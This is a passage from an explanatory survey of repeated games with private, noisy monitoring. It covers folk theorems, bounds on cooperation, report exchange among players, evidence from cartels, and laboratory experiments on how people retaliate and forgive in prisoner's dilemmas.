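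Groups of more than two face a further difficulty, because several players may have to act together to reward or punish one of them. Yamamoto has them use some blocks to send messages through their choice of actions. Because of noise, two players may read the same message differently, so he adds more blocks in which they agree on what it was. This lets him prove a folk theorem for prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players and any amount of noise, as long as the signals reveal something about the actions and are independent or nearly independent.

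### Pooling signals from several games at once

Two players who play many games at once can collect 100 signals without waiting 100 rounds. Suppose the players in the running example play 100 prisoner's dilemmas side by side in every round, with independent errors across the games. Each player either cooperates in all 100 games or defects in all of them. A player that counts more than 16 bad signals in a round defects in every game in the next round with probability 0.30.

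The incentives are the same as in the block of 100 rounds, but the punishment comes one round later, so the players can average 0.992 per game even at δ = 0.9. They also choose all 100 actions before they see any signals, so neither player can find out halfway through that it has already passed.

Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, study this possibility for firms that compete in several markets. Their strategy divides the markets into two groups, and players punish by defecting in the second group only. Each bad signal from the second group makes punishment more likely. In the first group, bad signals count only if every market produces one, so isolated errors have no effect.

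This strategy beats treating each market separately only if there are enough markets. With two markets and the running example's parameters, their formula gives an average payoff of 0.87 per market, compared with 0.955 if the players use the generous rule in each market separately. Adding markets can raise the payoff per market only when monitoring is imperfect.

### What the general folk theorems establish

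The folk theorems for private monitoring extend beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In 2006 Hörner and Olszewski proved one for general games in which each player observes the others almost perfectly. Their proof divides the game into blocks, as a review strategy does. A player's beliefs about earlier blocks do not matter at the start of a new one, but within a block the players coordinate by working out what the others have probably seen. Hörner and Olszewski later proved a similar result for almost-public monitoring.

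Sugaya then removed the need for signals that are nearly perfect, nearly public or independent. His general theorem, which circulated in 2012 and was published in 2022, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any payoffs above their guaranteed minimum under almost all private monitoring structures, provided there are enough different signals to tell the possible actions apart. The players don't need a separate channel for messages or public random events. The proof first lets them talk to each other and then replaces their messages with actions.

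These theorems prove only that suitable strategies exist for players who are patient enough, so they do not show that players with a given δ can cooperate. Iwasaki and colleagues object that Sugaya's strategies are too complicated and require players to be almost completely patient.

The theorems also do not explain how players would come to use such strategies. Two players who judge each other over blocks must already agree on when each block begins, how many bad signals trigger punishment and what the punishment is. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and it requires no such agreement.

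### How much cooperation a signal can support

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, ask how patience and accuracy together limit cooperation when neither is perfect. They prove that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The gain is what a player would add to its average one-round payoff by deviating, for example by defecting whenever it should cooperate. *Detectability* measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a defection in place of cooperation in the running example, it is

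(1 − 2ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)).

This is 7.1 when ε = 0.1, 0.17 when ε = 0.4 and zero when ε = 0.5, where the signal is uninformative. *Payoff variance* is how much a player's one-round payoff varies over the game when everyone follows the equilibrium. If it were zero, players would get the same payoff whatever they saw, so bad signals would have no consequences. With noisy signals, cooperation therefore has to break down sometimes even if nobody deviates.

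The block of 100 rounds helps to explain the square root. One extra defection changes the outcome of a review only if it pushes the count of bad signals over the limit. Even if the limit is set at the average of 10, the count lands exactly there in only 13 per cent of blocks. For blocks of 10,000 rounds, with the limit again at the average, this falls to 1.3 per cent. More patient players can use a block 100 times as long, with 100 times as much at stake, but each defection is only a tenth as likely to change the outcome. The incentive to cooperate in any one round therefore grows 10 times, not 100 times.

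Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The table shows the resulting upper limit on the two players' average payoff.

| Signal error (ε) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
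| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Where the ceiling is 0.50, the players can never both cooperate. The most they could do is take turns exploiting each other.

The bound holds for both public and private signals. To prove this, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a neutral mediator who receives all the players' signals and privately tells each player what to do. The mediator could arrange anything that players can achieve when they see only their own signals, so if cooperation can't be sustained with the mediator, it can't be sustained with private signals either.

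A payoff below the ceiling may still be unachievable. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the ceiling in this game is 0.997, while the generous rule yields 0.875. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse only for public signals, showing that cooperation is possible when detectability is much larger than 1 − δ and no signal is too rare.

Checking more often does not necessarily help players cooperate. If a firm reviews its sales every day instead of every week, δ moves closer to 1 because less time passes between decisions, but each day's sales contain less information. Wolitzky notes that detectability and 1 − δ can then shrink at the same rate, in which case players can typically sustain only partial cooperation.

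Larger groups need more information to sustain cooperation. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) consider groups in which independent noise affects each player's action. They show that cooperation is impossible if the amount of information the signals can carry per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future.

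## Exchanging reports to rebuild a common record

If players can talk, they can also deal with private signals by each announcing what they saw after every round. Nobody can check the announcements, but everyone hears them, so the players have a common record on which to base punishment and forgiveness.

A false bad signal can set off a death spiral between two tit-for-tat players. If player 1 announces the signal, however, player 2 learns that player 1 thinks it saw a defection, and both know when the punishment will begin and end. Honest reports turn private monitoring into public monitoring. In the running example, two contrite players can then cooperate in 92 per cent of rounds instead of 50 per cent.

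Two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* developed this idea. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report their signals, and prove folk theorems for them. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies the efficiency lost in making the reports honest.

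Communication matters under private monitoring because the players have different information. Awaya and Krishna (2019) point out in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that under perfect or public monitoring, communication does not change the payoffs players can reach in the standard equilibria, provided they can already observe public random events.

### What a player gains by lying

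The announcements are *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. A player will therefore lie if a false report leads to better treatment.

In the two-period game, suppose the players choose G if both report good signals and B otherwise. Now suppose player 1 cooperates and gets a bad signal. If it tells the truth, both choose B and it gets 1. If it claims a good signal, there is a 90 per cent chance that player 2 also reports one, so player 1 gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. Player 1 does better to hide the bad signal, even if it is certain that player 2 defected, because the punishment hurts both of them. Player 2 can then defect without fear that player 1 will report the bad signal.

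A punishment that hurts only the accused creates the opposite temptation, to invent bad signals. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a bad report about player 2 lets player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates. In the running example, player 1 then gets 1.36 in that round instead of 1.

### Using reports only to reward or punish others

Player 1 has no reason to hide or invent anything if its report about player 2 changes only other players' payoffs. Suppose a player pays a fine whenever someone reports a bad signal about it. In the running example, defecting gains a player 0.357 and makes a bad signal 80 percentage points more likely, so the fine must be at least 0.357/0.8, or about 0.45, to deter defection.

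With two players, there is nobody suitable to receive this fine, because player 1 would invent accusations to collect it. The players therefore have to destroy the money or do something equivalent, such as cooperating less in later rounds. A player who always cooperates still pays the fine 10 per cent of the time because of false signals, which lowers its average payoff to 0.955, the same as under the generous rule.

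A third player can receive the money. Suppose player 1 reports on player 2, player 2 on player 3, and player 3 on player 1, and each fine goes to the player who is neither the accuser nor the accused. When everyone cooperates, each player receives as much in fines as it pays, on average, and so gets the full payoff of 1. No player's report affects its own income. Players without money can achieve something similar by favouring the third player in later rounds.

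McLean and colleagues explain that the conditions of Kandori and Matsushima's folk theorem require that, for any two players, the signals of everyone else reveal whether one of the two has deviated and which one. In a two-player game, there are no other players to provide those signals.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the theorem to firms that have agreed to tell each other about security breaches. Each firm would rather keep its own breaches secret, and the others can only guess whether it has done so. The theorem implies that sufficiently patient firms can sustain the agreement by reporting their private assessments of one another.

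### When two reports conflict

Suppose player 1 reports a bad signal and player 2 insists that it cooperated. Three explanations are consistent with these two reports.

| What happened | Player 1's report | Player 2's report | What an observer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 defected and denies it | Honest | False | Bad signal about player 2 |
| Player 2 cooperated and player 1 misread it | Honest | Honest | Good signal about player 2 |
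| Player 2 cooperated and player 1 invented the bad signal | False | Honest | Good signal about player 2 |

An observer could also report on player 2, using a signal that is independent of player 1's and wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the conflicting reports leave a 50 per cent chance that player 2 defected, a bad signal from the observer raises this to 90 per cent and a good one lowers it to 10 per cent.

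If only the observer's report determines player 2's fine, player 1 gains nothing by inventing a bad signal, so it doesn't matter that the observer cannot tell whether player 1 lied or made an honest mistake. The observer must not receive the fine, or it would have the same reason to lie that player 1 had before.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996) prove a folk theorem for players who see some of the others' actions perfectly and can make public announcements about them, as long as at least two others observe each player's actions. If two observers of the same action contradict each other, one of them must be lying.

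### Delaying the reports

Compte shows that players can deter deviations with a smaller loss of payoffs by delaying their reports. With three or more players, this lets him prove a folk theorem for payoffs that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the one-round game. Two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

The earlier block of 100 rounds shows why delay helps. Suppose two very patient players keep their signals private until the end of the block, then announce how many were bad. A player with more than 16 bad signals against it pays a fine of about 36.5, which the players destroy. A player who always cooperates is fined in only 2 per cent of blocks, so it loses about 0.75 per block to false alarms on average, compared with about 4.5 if there were a separate fine after every round.

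Postponing the fines is not enough if players announce their signals immediately. A player who learned the review's result early would defect for the rest of the block, as in Sugaya's year-long review.

### Checking one report against another

In all of these schemes, a player does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth. Awaya and Krishna show how correlated signals can make honesty strictly better. Their example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the first period of Wolitzky's game, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 3.

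Each player receives either a red or a blue signal. Both colours are equally likely whatever the players do, so a player learns nothing about the other's action from their own signal alone. But the two signals differ with only a small probability m if both players cooperate, and half the time if anyone defects.

Without communication, the players cannot cooperate at all, because a defection doesn't change the other player's chance of seeing either colour. If they can talk, they can announce their colours after each round, cooperate as long as the announcements match, and defect forever after the first mismatch.

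Suppose m is 1 per cent and both players have cooperated. A player who reports honestly then has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mismatch. If it always says "red", the chance is 50 per cent, and if it always names the wrong colour, the chance is 99 per cent. A player who has defected faces a 50 per cent chance whatever it says. Two players who follow the rule each average

2(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δm),

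which is 1.83 when δ = 0.9. Defecting once and then returning to the rule averages only 1.13. The scheme is sensitive to accidental mismatches, however. If m is 10 per cent, the players can still cooperate in equilibrium, but their average payoff falls to 1.05.

The players have to report at the same time, since whoever reported second could repeat what the other had said. Aoyagi (2005) notes that the early models of communication also assume public and simultaneous reports.

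Signals like these can arise when cooperation means doing careful work. For example, two experts who study the same question usually reach the same answer if both make an effort, but an expert who shirks has to guess and agrees with the other only half the time.

For communication to help, the signals must be more strongly correlated when the players cooperate. Awaya and Krishna reverse the example, so that the signals nearly always match when both players defect, and otherwise the signals are independent. A player can then defect and choose its announcement at random. The reports look exactly as they would if it had cooperated, so communication cannot help these players.

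More generally, Awaya and Krishna prove that for any high but fixed δ, there are signals for which some equilibrium with communication does better than every equilibrium without it. This is compatible with Sugaya's folk theorem, which needs no communication, because that theorem lets δ approach 1. Awaya and Krishna's proof requires very noisy signals. In this prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, their general bound rules out full cooperation without communication only if a defection changes the probabilities of the other player's signals by less than about 2 percentage points, compared with 80 points in the running example.

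McLean and colleagues ask when players can have strict incentives throughout. In their equilibria, a player who deviates in an action, or in a message that affects later play, loses at least a fixed amount, whatever the players have announced before. Their conditions apply to all players' messages jointly and are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's. A player who is being held to the minimum payoff must also strictly prefer the assigned action to any other. The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement because a player who cooperates with a defector loses ℓ compared with defecting.

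Players cannot strictly prefer to report honestly if their signals are independent. A player then expects the same reports from the others whatever it has seen, so the announcement that is best after a good signal is also best after a bad one. The players in the running example can therefore be willing to report honestly, but only if they are indifferent between reports.

### Do people use the information in matching reports?

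Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can learn from such correlation. They made both signals public, as if the subjects had already reported them honestly, so subjects could not lie.

The analysis covers 136 students, each of whom played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a different partner each time. Before each game, the partners could chat for two minutes. The game continued after each round with probability 0.8, signals were wrong 20 per cent of the time, and g and ℓ were both 0.8.

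The two signals were independent in the control treatment. In the other treatment, they were identical when the players chose the same action and independent otherwise. So if they differed, exactly one player had defected, and a player who had cooperated knew it was the other. Cooperating until the signals differed and then defecting forever was therefore an equilibrium. In the control treatment, ordinary grim trigger was an equilibrium only if δ was at least 0.81, just above the actual value.

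Cooperation was about as common with correlated signals (78 per cent on average) as with independent ones (79 per cent), although Bao and colleagues expected correlation to increase it. In the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with correlated signals, compared with 9 points in the control treatment.

Subjects did use the correlation. The best-fitting model assigns 40 per cent of them to permanent defection after a mismatch and another 16 per cent to a version of tit-for-tat that responds to mismatches. Other players defected often enough to trigger these punishments, and most of those who punished did not forgive. In the control treatment, the model assigns 76 per cent of subjects to unconditional cooperation. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about the partner alone, subjects cooperated again 79 per cent of the time in the control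 treatment but only 33 per cent of the time when such a mismatch proved that the partner had defected. (The exact shares depend on which strategies the model includes. With a longer list, a lenient version of grim trigger was the most common strategy under correlation.)

The treatments also differed less in theory than Bao and colleagues suggest. The earlier formula for generous tit-for-tat gives a cooperative equilibrium in the control treatment, with a retaliation intensity of 0.93 and an average payoff of 0.73, although they write that none exists. Perfect correlation could still have raised the average payoff to 1. However, subjects in the control treatment were far more lenient than either equilibrium requires.

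### A costly private reassurance

A message about what the sender is about to do can also help. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members live for two periods. Each encounter pairs an old member of one group with a young member of the other, and both choose peace or conflict. The young player gets a noisy signal of what the old player did, and that signal is all the young player remembers when old.

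Normal players prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other player will choose it. For example, suppose a player gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful player and −1 from being attacked while peaceful. The player then needs to be at least two thirds sure that the other will choose peace. But a group may be of a bad type that always chooses conflict.

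An old player who remembers an attack, perhaps wrongly, is tempted to strike first, but can instead send the young player a costly private reassurance. The cost must be intermediate, because bad types would imitate the message if the cost were too low, and nobody would send it if the cost were too high. In the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, normal players sometimes send the message after a bad memory and never after a good one. Bad types imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver indifferent between peace and conflict.

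Conflict between two normal groups then breaks out less often, but once begun it lasts as long as before. It ends only when a player mistakes conflict for peace, which takes ten periods on average if signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The reassurance reaches only one person and leaves no record for later generations.

A small chance that a message leaks to the public changes the outcome. Future players may respond to a leaked success by keeping the peace permanently, and to a leaked failure by distrusting each other permanently. A shared record thus helps players coordinate, but they may coordinate on conflict. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov favour public pledges if audiences can agree to forgive after one success, and private channels otherwise.

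### Cartels that shared their sales figures

The best-known field evidence on shared reports comes from cartels. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) model firms that cannot see each other's prices or sales. The firms report their own sales and compensate one another based on these reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz derive conditions under which honest reporting is an equilibrium and find that the scheme fits cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins.

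In the lysine cartel, Ajinomoto and Sewon suggested giving each firm its own region, but Archer Daniels Midland persuaded the other members to adopt sales quotas instead, as Harrington and Skrzypacz recount from European Commission decisions. Firms with quotas need to know each other's sales to tell whether someone has exceeded its quota. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, the cartels that Harrington and Skrzypacz studied worked hard to share sales figures and used sales between firms to transfer profits. These transfers work like the fines in the three-player example, because they punish one firm without destroying the money.

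A firm that has sold too much still has a reason to understate its sales. The lysine producers apparently did not rely on incentives alone to prevent this, since *Information exchange in cartels* reports that an outside consulting firm audited their figures.

The firms in these cases thought sharing sales data was worth the trouble and legal risk, but the cases don't show how the cartels would have fared without it. Besides monitoring, cartels also communicate to agree on terms and to keep out new competitors, as Levenstein and Suslow note in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*.

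### When keeping information private works better

Some cartels have instead kept each member's actions and results hidden from the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain that better information can help a firm find a more profitable way to cheat.

Suppose each firm has a monopoly in its home market and has agreed to stay out of the others'. A firm that enters a rival's market gains 10 if demand there is high and 2 if it is low, and the two are equally likely. It then loses 7 when the others punish it. If shared sales data let the firm see when demand is high, it will enter then. If the data are private, it expects to gain only 6 from entering, which is less than the punishment would cost, so it stays out.

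These firms lose little from privacy if a raid is obvious from the victim's own sales. An earlier draft of Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) accordingly gives conditions under which privacy is best for cartels that divide up home markets. Sharing data is more useful when firms sell in the same market and cannot tell from their own sales whether a rival has cheated, as in Stigler's example and the lysine quota scheme.

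*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a ring of firms that rigged auctions. When the firms were worried about cheating, they kept the chosen winner's bid secret from those that were supposed to lose. A firm that wanted to cheat then did not know how low it had to bid, and might break the agreement without winning the contract. The winner can increase this uncertainty by randomising its bid. Using a model fitted to the ring's bids, Kawai and colleagues estimate that randomising could raise profits by about 56 per cent. They did not get this figure by comparing similar rings with and without secrecy.

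Firms can also share only part of their data. *Information exchange in cartels* mentions a cartel that switched from exchanging each firm's sales figures to exchanging only totals. Totals don't hide individual sales when there are only two firms, because each can subtract its own sales from the total. The Japanese competition authority therefore prohibited the only two firms in the titanium sponge industry from exchanging even totals.

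A mediator offers more control over who learns what. In a *communication equilibrium*, players report privately to a mediator, who privately recommends an action to each, and no player gains by lying or ignoring the recommendation. *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* requires these incentives to hold after every history of the mediator's messages, and derives a folk theorem for private monitoring.

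Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm used by several competitors, that observes market demand and decides what to tell the firms. To maximise the firms' joint profit, the intermediary should disclose the exact level of demand only when demand is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, it should disclose only that demand is high, so that the firms cannot tell when undercutting each other is most tempting.

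These results matter for competition law because firms under investigation can cite a lack of shared data as evidence that they did not collude. MIT News reports Wolitzky's view that collusion may not require so much sharing, which weakens that defence.

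## How people play when signals are private

In theory, two patient players with private signals can end up anywhere between constant defection and nearly full cooperation. Laboratory experiments show where in that range people fall. Aoyagi and colleagues varied only who could see the signals, while Kayaba and colleagues kept the signals private and varied their accuracy.

### The same game under three kinds of monitoring

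The running example takes its parameters from an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues with 206 subjects at New York University. Of these, 66 played with perfect monitoring, 68 with public monitoring and 72 with private monitoring. A computer paired subjects anonymously and kept each pair together for a whole game. Cooperation is much more fragile when partners change every round. Each game ended with probability 0.1 after each round, and the computer then formed new pairs for the next game. Subjects played between 9 and 22 games, depending on the session.

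After each game, all subjects saw the full record of both players' actions and signals, so those with private signals learned as much about how others play as subjects in the other treatments did. Subjects with perfect monitoring also received random payoffs, with the same probabilities as in the other treatments. Any difference between the treatments should therefore come from what subjects could see during a game.

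The figures below are from the 2015 working paper. Unless noted otherwise, they cover the last four games of each session, when subjects had some experience.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players chose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |

Subjects cooperated as often with private signals as with perfect monitoring. They cooperated 12 percentage points more often with public signals than in either other treatment, but only the gap between public and perfect monitoring is statistically significant. Estimates of gaps this size are imprecise because there were only four sessions per treatment and the tests allow for subjects in the same session influencing one another.

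When g = ℓ, the players' average payoff on the normalised scale equals their cooperation rate. Subjects with private signals therefore earned about 0.46 on average, compared with 0 if both players always defect and 0.955 if both use the generous rule.

The rate at which players' actions matched was about 5 points lower under private monitoring than under public monitoring. The working paper describes this gap as statistically significant in its text, but in its summary of the same result it describes the rate under private monitoring as "insignificantly" lower.

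After the first round, partners' actions under private monitoring matched 12 percentage points more often than they would have if partners had chosen independently at the observed rates. Aoyagi and colleagues take this as a sign that subjects could partly anticipate each other. But actions can match even if partners don't agree about the past. If one always defects and the other defects in response to bad signals, both will soon be defecting.

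### What subjects did after a good or bad signal

The next table shows how often subjects cooperated, given their own last action and the signal they received about their partner. Under perfect monitoring, the signal is the partner's action.

| Last round | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Defected, good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
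| Defected, bad signal | 11% | 14% | 11% |

Subjects with private signals who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal defected about half the time. In theory, a player who is sure of the other's cooperation should ignore a bad signal. These subjects could not be sure, because 39 per cent of their partners defected in round 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bad signal in round 1 was correct was

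(0.39 × 0.9) / (0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.1) = 0.85.

In Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium, players create the same kind of doubt by randomising at the start. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that random pairing has the same effect, because a subject might meet a grim trigger player or someone who always defects.

Even so, subjects had some reason to give a partner another chance. If everyone who cooperated in round 1 had been using grim trigger, there would have been a 13 per cent chance that a partner was still cooperating after a bad signal. That is almost exactly the threshold calculated earlier for δ = 0.9, so a selfish player would have been close to indifferent between continuing and giving up. Many partners were more lenient than grim trigger, which made trying again more worthwhile.

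The table also shows that few people used win-stay, lose-shift. After defecting, a player using this strategy cooperates if the signal is bad and defects again if it is good. Subjects with private signals who had just defected instead cooperated more often after a good signal (35 per cent of the time) than after a bad one (11 per cent).

After a good signal, subjects cooperated 92 per cent of the time if they had just cooperated and 35 per cent if they had just defected. A tit-for-tat player, generous or not, would cooperate equally often in both cases. But the subjects who had just defected include some who always defect, so these averages combine different strategies.

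### Estimating strategies from choices

To separate the strategies, both research teams used a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011:

1. The researchers list possible strategies, each of which specifies what to do after every private history.
2. They assume that each subject uses one of these strategies in all the games they analyse, but sometimes takes the other action by mistake.
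3. For each subject and each strategy, they calculate the probability of the subject's actual choices.
4. They find the share of each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that together make all the subjects' choices most likely.

If φₛ is the share of strategy s and Pᵢ(s) is the probability that subject i would make the observed choices when using it, the method maximises

Σᵢ ln( Σₛ φₛPᵢ(s) ).

For example, suppose a subject makes 40 choices, of which 36 fit tit-for-tat and 30 fit grim trigger. If people make mistakes 15 per cent of the time, the subject's choices are (0.85/0.15)⁶, or about 33,000, times as likely under tit-for-tat. So 40 choices can be enough to distinguish two strategies if both are on the list. If a subject uses an unlisted strategy, the method assigns the subject to the closest listed ones and treats the remaining differences as mistakes.

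Aoyagi and colleagues listed 15 strategies, most of which players had used in earlier experiments. The table groups the main ones. "Lenient tit-for-tat" covers variants in which a player defects only after two or three bad signals in a row.

| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31.4% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Always cooperate | 2.4% | 19.6% | 3.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
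| Grim trigger | 11.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Lenient tit-for-tat | 26.3% | 34.5% | 12.3% |
| Lenient grim trigger | 6.9% | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Counting rule | 0.0% | 11.4% | 19.5% |

With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy was the counting rule, which Aoyagi and colleagues call *Sum2*. A player using it keeps a running score that starts at 0. Each good signal adds 1, up to a maximum of 2, and each bad signal subtracts 1, down to a minimum of −2. The player cooperates as long as the score is at least 0. (The working paper's diagram of the rule has one state fewer than this description requires, so the exact limits are uncertain.)

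This simple rule distinguishes well between noise and steady defection. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the score has reached 2. If the partner always cooperates, false signals take 1,020 rounds on average to push the score below 0. If the partner switches to constant defection, the player stops cooperating after 3.6 rounds on average. Under grim trigger, a player facing a steady cooperator stops cooperating at the first false signal, which comes after ten rounds on average.

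The rule shares a weakness with reviews that set too lenient a limit. When the score is 2, a partner can defect once and usually escape punishment, because the next good signal restores the score. The rule is also strict at the start, since a single bad signal in round 1 makes the player defect.

An earlier experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti found people using the counting rule when signals were public. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that the rule may be popular when signals are private because it is the simplest rule of thumb that works in that case.

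### More lenient, but not clearly more forgiving

The best evidence that private signals make people more lenient comes from subjects who had always cooperated and had seen only good signals until the last round. After their first bad signal, cooperation fell much further with perfect monitoring than with public or private signals. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference between public and private signals is not.

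The estimated strategies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lenient strategies account for 33 per cent of subjects with perfect monitoring, 48 per cent with public signals and 51 per cent with private ones, but the difference between perfect and private is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). These figures leave out subjects who always cooperate, because they do not respond to signals. One could reasonably count them as lenient too, since they never punish a bad signal. Including them raises the shares to 36 per cent with perfect monitoring, 68 per cent with public signals and 54 per cent with private ones, so subjects look considerably more lenient with public signals than with private ones.

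The evidence on forgiveness is mixed:

- Forgiving strategies account for 46 per cent of subjects with perfect monitoring, 53 per cent with public signals and 45 per cent with private ones. The difference between public and private is not statistically significant.
- Among subjects who had started by cooperating and were in their first run of defections, a single good signal was most likely to restore cooperation under perfect monitoring. After two good signals in a row, those with perfect monitoring were less likely to return to cooperation than those with public signals.
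- Among all subjects who had just defected and received a good signal, cooperation was least common with perfect monitoring (22 per cent) and most common with public signals (47 per cent).

In the abstract of the working paper, Aoyagi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strategies are less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring. In the abstract of the 2019 published version, they say only that noisy monitoring, whether public or private, makes strategies more complex and more lenient than perfect monitoring does. The data better support this more cautious conclusion.

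In an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, both players could see the moves that the computer had flipped, and this public noise made people more lenient and more forgiving. Aoyagi and colleagues broadly confirmed this in their treatment with public signals. Forgiveness is harder to predict with private signals because it comes later in a game, when a player can no longer easily tell whether the partner is willing to cooperate or is punishing an apparent defection.

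Public noise does not consistently raise or lower overall cooperation. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, adding a small amount of noise increased cooperation in an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues but reduced it in a 2009 experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette.

### Worse signals without harsher retaliation

Kayaba and colleagues recruited 224 students at the University of Tokyo. Half of them received signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half received signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. Each subject played five games, which lasted 30 rounds on average. In each round, each player got 60 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 70 and the cooperator got 5. Subjects did not see their payoffs after each round, so they had only the signal to judge by.

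The figures are from the 2019 version of the study, and the abstract of the version Kayaba and colleagues published in 2020 gives the same conclusions.

| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation intensity | 0.365 | 0.289 |
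| Intensity required for equilibrium | 0.235 | 0.47 |

Less accurate signals reduced cooperation. They also slightly reduced subjects' retaliation intensity, although the generous tit-for-tat equilibrium requires it to double.

Defecting gained a subject 10 points immediately. At 90 per cent accuracy, it also made the partner about 29 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round. The partner's cooperation was worth 55 points, so the expected loss was 15.5 points after discounting. At 70 per cent accuracy, defecting made the partner only about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate, and the expected loss was 6.1 points. If partners responded only to their last signal, a selfish subject therefore did better to cooperate at 90 per cent accuracy and to defect at 70 per cent.

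Kayaba and colleagues estimate that when signals were 70 per cent accurate, only 4.5 per cent of subjects always defected and 88 per cent used broadly cooperative strategies. Selfish incentives alone cannot explain that much cooperation.

The retaliation intensities in the table pool all the subjects' choices. Partners who respond to signals cooperate more with cooperative subjects, who therefore receive more good signals and make a larger share of the choices that follow good signals. Pooling therefore makes people seem more responsive to signals than they are. Researchers can avoid this by calculating each subject's intensity separately and then averaging the results. The table below shows these averages for both experiments.

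| Experiment | Signals | Required intensity | Observed intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Perfect | 0.292 | 0.354 |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Public, 90% accuracy | 0.365 | 0.249 |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Private, 90% accuracy | 0.365 | 0.295 |
| Kayaba and colleagues | Private, 90% accuracy | 0.235 | 0.297 |
| Kayaba and colleagues | Private, 70% accuracy | 0.47 | 0.247 |

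When private signals were 90 per cent accurate, subjects in New York and Tokyo retaliated with almost the same intensity. The equilibrium required much stronger retaliation in New York because the temptation to defect was greater there. This suggests that people do not adjust their retaliation to the payoffs as the equilibrium requires, although one match between two different groups could be a coincidence.

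Both experiments also suggest that people retaliate more when their information is better, whereas the theory predicts the reverse. In the data of Aoyagi and colleagues, the difference between perfect and private monitoring is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.104). In round 2 alone, retaliation is instead weakest with perfect monitoring and strongest with private signals, but these differences are not statistically significant either.

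Subjects may be responding to how much a signal tells them. From the cooperation rates in the Tokyo experiment, one can work out how often a partner had really cooperated:

| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner had cooperated, given a good signal | 98% | 78% |
| Partner had cooperated, given a bad signal | 38% | 39% |
| Difference | 60 points | 39 points |

A bad signal was about equally reliable in both treatments, because partners defected more often in the treatment with worse signals. But a good signal was much less reliable at 70 per cent accuracy. A subject who wanted to treat partners as they had probably behaved would therefore distinguish less between good and bad signals when accuracy was low, whereas players in the equilibrium distinguish more, because they need to deter defection. This explanation fits the averages but remains untested. Kayaba and colleagues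 suggest more generally that people have motives for retaliating beyond maximising their own payoff.

### Do people wait for more evidence or forgive at random?

Suppose a subject cooperates after half of all bad signals. The subject may be choosing at random each time, as in generous tit-for-tat, or may be waiting for two bad signals in a row before defecting. The subject's response to a second consecutive bad signal can distinguish the two strategies. A subject who chooses at random is as likely to cooperate after the second signal as after the first, while one who was waiting will now defect.

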